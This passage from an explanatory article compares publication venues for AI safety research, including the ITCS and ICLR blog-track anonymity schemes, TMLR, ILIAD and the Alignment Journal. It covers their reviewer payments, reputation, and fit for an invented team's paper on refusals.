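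This is some evidence that hiding authors' names can work, though the reviews date from 2022, before language models were good at guessing authors. It is weaker evidence that revealing names late prevents bias. ITCS had no comparison group that never saw the names, and reviewers may have changed their scores for other reasons, such as reading each other's reviews. They may also have been reluctant to change submitted scores while still letting the names influence what they said in the discussion.

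The ITCS method would help forum authors because a reviewer who thought they had copied somebody else's post would learn the truth when the names appeared and could correct the review. But it can't protect them from a reviewer who had read the post and remembered who wrote it. Conflicts of interest were also difficult to detect at ITCS while the names were hidden, which would be a worse problem in a small field like AI safety.

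ICLR uses a different compromise for its blog post track, which reviews posts instead of papers. Authors submit an anonymised post through GitHub, and an automated system publishes it at a public address. Reviewers read it there and write their reviews on OpenReview. ICLR asks them not to look at the post's edit history or closed submissions, which could reveal the authors. It suggests that authors who want full anonymity create a new GitHub account just for the track.

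ICLR argues that this process is "no less double-blind" than reviewing a paper that is already on arXiv. That is fair, and the blog post may be harder to trace, since an arXiv page usually shows the authors' names. But if the team has already put the same text on LessWrong, a reviewer could find it by searching for a sentence from the submission.

The blog track is also fairly quick. In ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for the 2026 conference, submissions were due on 7 December 2025 and decisions by 21 February, 76 days later, compared with 120 days for ordinary papers. But the track has a narrower purpose. ICLR asks for posts that review past work, offer a new perspective on existing ideas, discuss issues such as reproducibility or the effects of AI on society, or describe research ideas that didn't work out. A careful literature review or a failed experiment from a forum would fit well, but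 a new positive result would be better submitted as a paper.

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, uses ordinary double-blind review but accepts submissions at any time instead of by a yearly deadline. The anonymised paper and its reviews are public on OpenReview. TMLR lets authors post preprints, and its template has a preprint setting that adds their names and removes any mention of TMLR. An earlier forum post should be acceptable too, by the same analogy with arXiv that applies at the conferences.

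TMLR's editors ask whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, so a paper doesn't have to seem important to get in. This suits safety researchers who fear that reviewers will judge their work by its short-term use to machine learning. But submissions are public on OpenReview, as at ICLR, so a forum reader who recognizes a title or abstract can still match it to the post and identify the authors.

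### Who will review the papers?

The large conferences get many of their reviewers by requiring authors to review. A small venue can't easily do this without repeating ILIAD's mistake of assigning reviewers papers they don't understand. ILIAD and the Alignment Journal have both turned to paying reviewers. The table compares ILIAD's rates for its second issue with a starting proposal that the Alignment Journal published before it opened.

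| | ILIAD's second issue | Proposal for the Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted within three weeks | $200 | $600 |
| Excellent review of the same paper within two weeks, plus the reviewer abstract | $500 | $1,500 |
| Average cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

Under the proposal, the journal would pay reviewers $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and add $100 for each week the review came in before a four-week deadline. The founders expected to adjust the rates, or even abandon payment if it had bad effects. They worried that editors might pay their friends more and that outsiders might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some reviewers can't accept payment, including many government employees and foreign students on education visas. The founders offered to donate the money to a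 charity of the reviewer's choice instead, but admitted this was a weaker incentive.

ILIAD paid its reviewers, with mixed results. They sent their first reports promptly but replied more slowly after the conference. The conference ended on 29 August 2025, a little over two months after the deadline for papers, so at least some reviews probably missed the two-month target. The organisers couldn't tell whether the money or the approaching conference had made the first reports prompt.

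It is too early to judge how well the Alignment Journal finds reviewers. When it opened, the four papers on its homepage needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had none. The papers may have just arrived, and the journal's four-week target for a review would leave plenty of time to find the rest.

Paying reviewers would also be hard at a large conference. At $500 each, the reviews for ICLR 2026 alone would have cost about $38 million. The Alignment Journal can afford to pay because it is small and has philanthropic funding. A pooled donor fund paid for its first year, with extra support from two other organisations. An author who cares about a permanent record might reasonably ask what happens if the donors lose interest.

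### Will a university count the publication?

A new journal has no reputation, and a hiring committee may never have heard of it. The Alignment Journal uses permanent identifiers for its papers and a registered journal number to look more familiar to universities. Its editors and advisers include professors at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and one adviser, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026. This should help, but a committee that gives credit for NeurIPS papers may not do the same for papers in this journal.

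Specialist journals can also get a bad reputation. In a discussion under *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a commenter recalled people treating an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as somewhere to send work just "so that it's published somewhere". The Alignment Journal could get the same reputation if it mostly receives papers that conferences have rejected. The founders made it archival partly to avoid this, because they thought archival publications get more respect. But they recognised that some researchers would be wary of giving a paper's only formal publication to an untested journal.

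Authors give up less by publishing in the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, since they can publish the work again, but the benefits are also smaller. Google Scholar indexes the papers, which makes them easier to find and cite, though a university would probably treat them as workshop papers.

An ICLR blog post carries the name of a well-known conference, and in 2025 ICLR let authors present accepted posts as posters at the main conference. In 2022 ICLR described the selected posts as proceedings of the blog track and told readers how to cite them. A committee may still give a blog post less weight than a full paper. Of the venues that accept openly posted work, TMLR probably offers the safest credential for a machine learning career, but it keeps the anonymity rules that the others relax.

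### Where could Moreau's team send its paper?

The Alignment Journal would probably desk-reject the work on refusals by Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss, the team in the invented example, even though it specializes in alignment. It declines without review interpretability results that report what researchers found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". The journal looks for claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. It does welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, but a pattern that predicts refusals is not obviously evidence of misalignment.

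ILIAD's organisers would probably turn the paper away too. When a reader asked which topics they accepted, they said they generally avoided subjects that already had good journals, such as almost all interpretability. They were willing to review unusual papers imperfectly if those papers would otherwise get no review.

TMLR or one of the three conferences would suit the current paper better than the journal. The team would have a much better chance at the journal if it could prove that a certain kind of model must show some internal sign before refusing a request, and used the experiments to test that claim. But that is a different research project, and the team has no reason to take it on just to avoid anonymising the submission.

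The new venues are more useful to a theorist with a forty-page argument about the nature of agency. The few experts able to check it have probably already read it on the Alignment Forum. Anonymity would offer little protection, so the theorist gives up less by submitting to a journal that doesn't provide it. A less well-known theorist still takes a risk, because the same experts will see that the author is a stranger.
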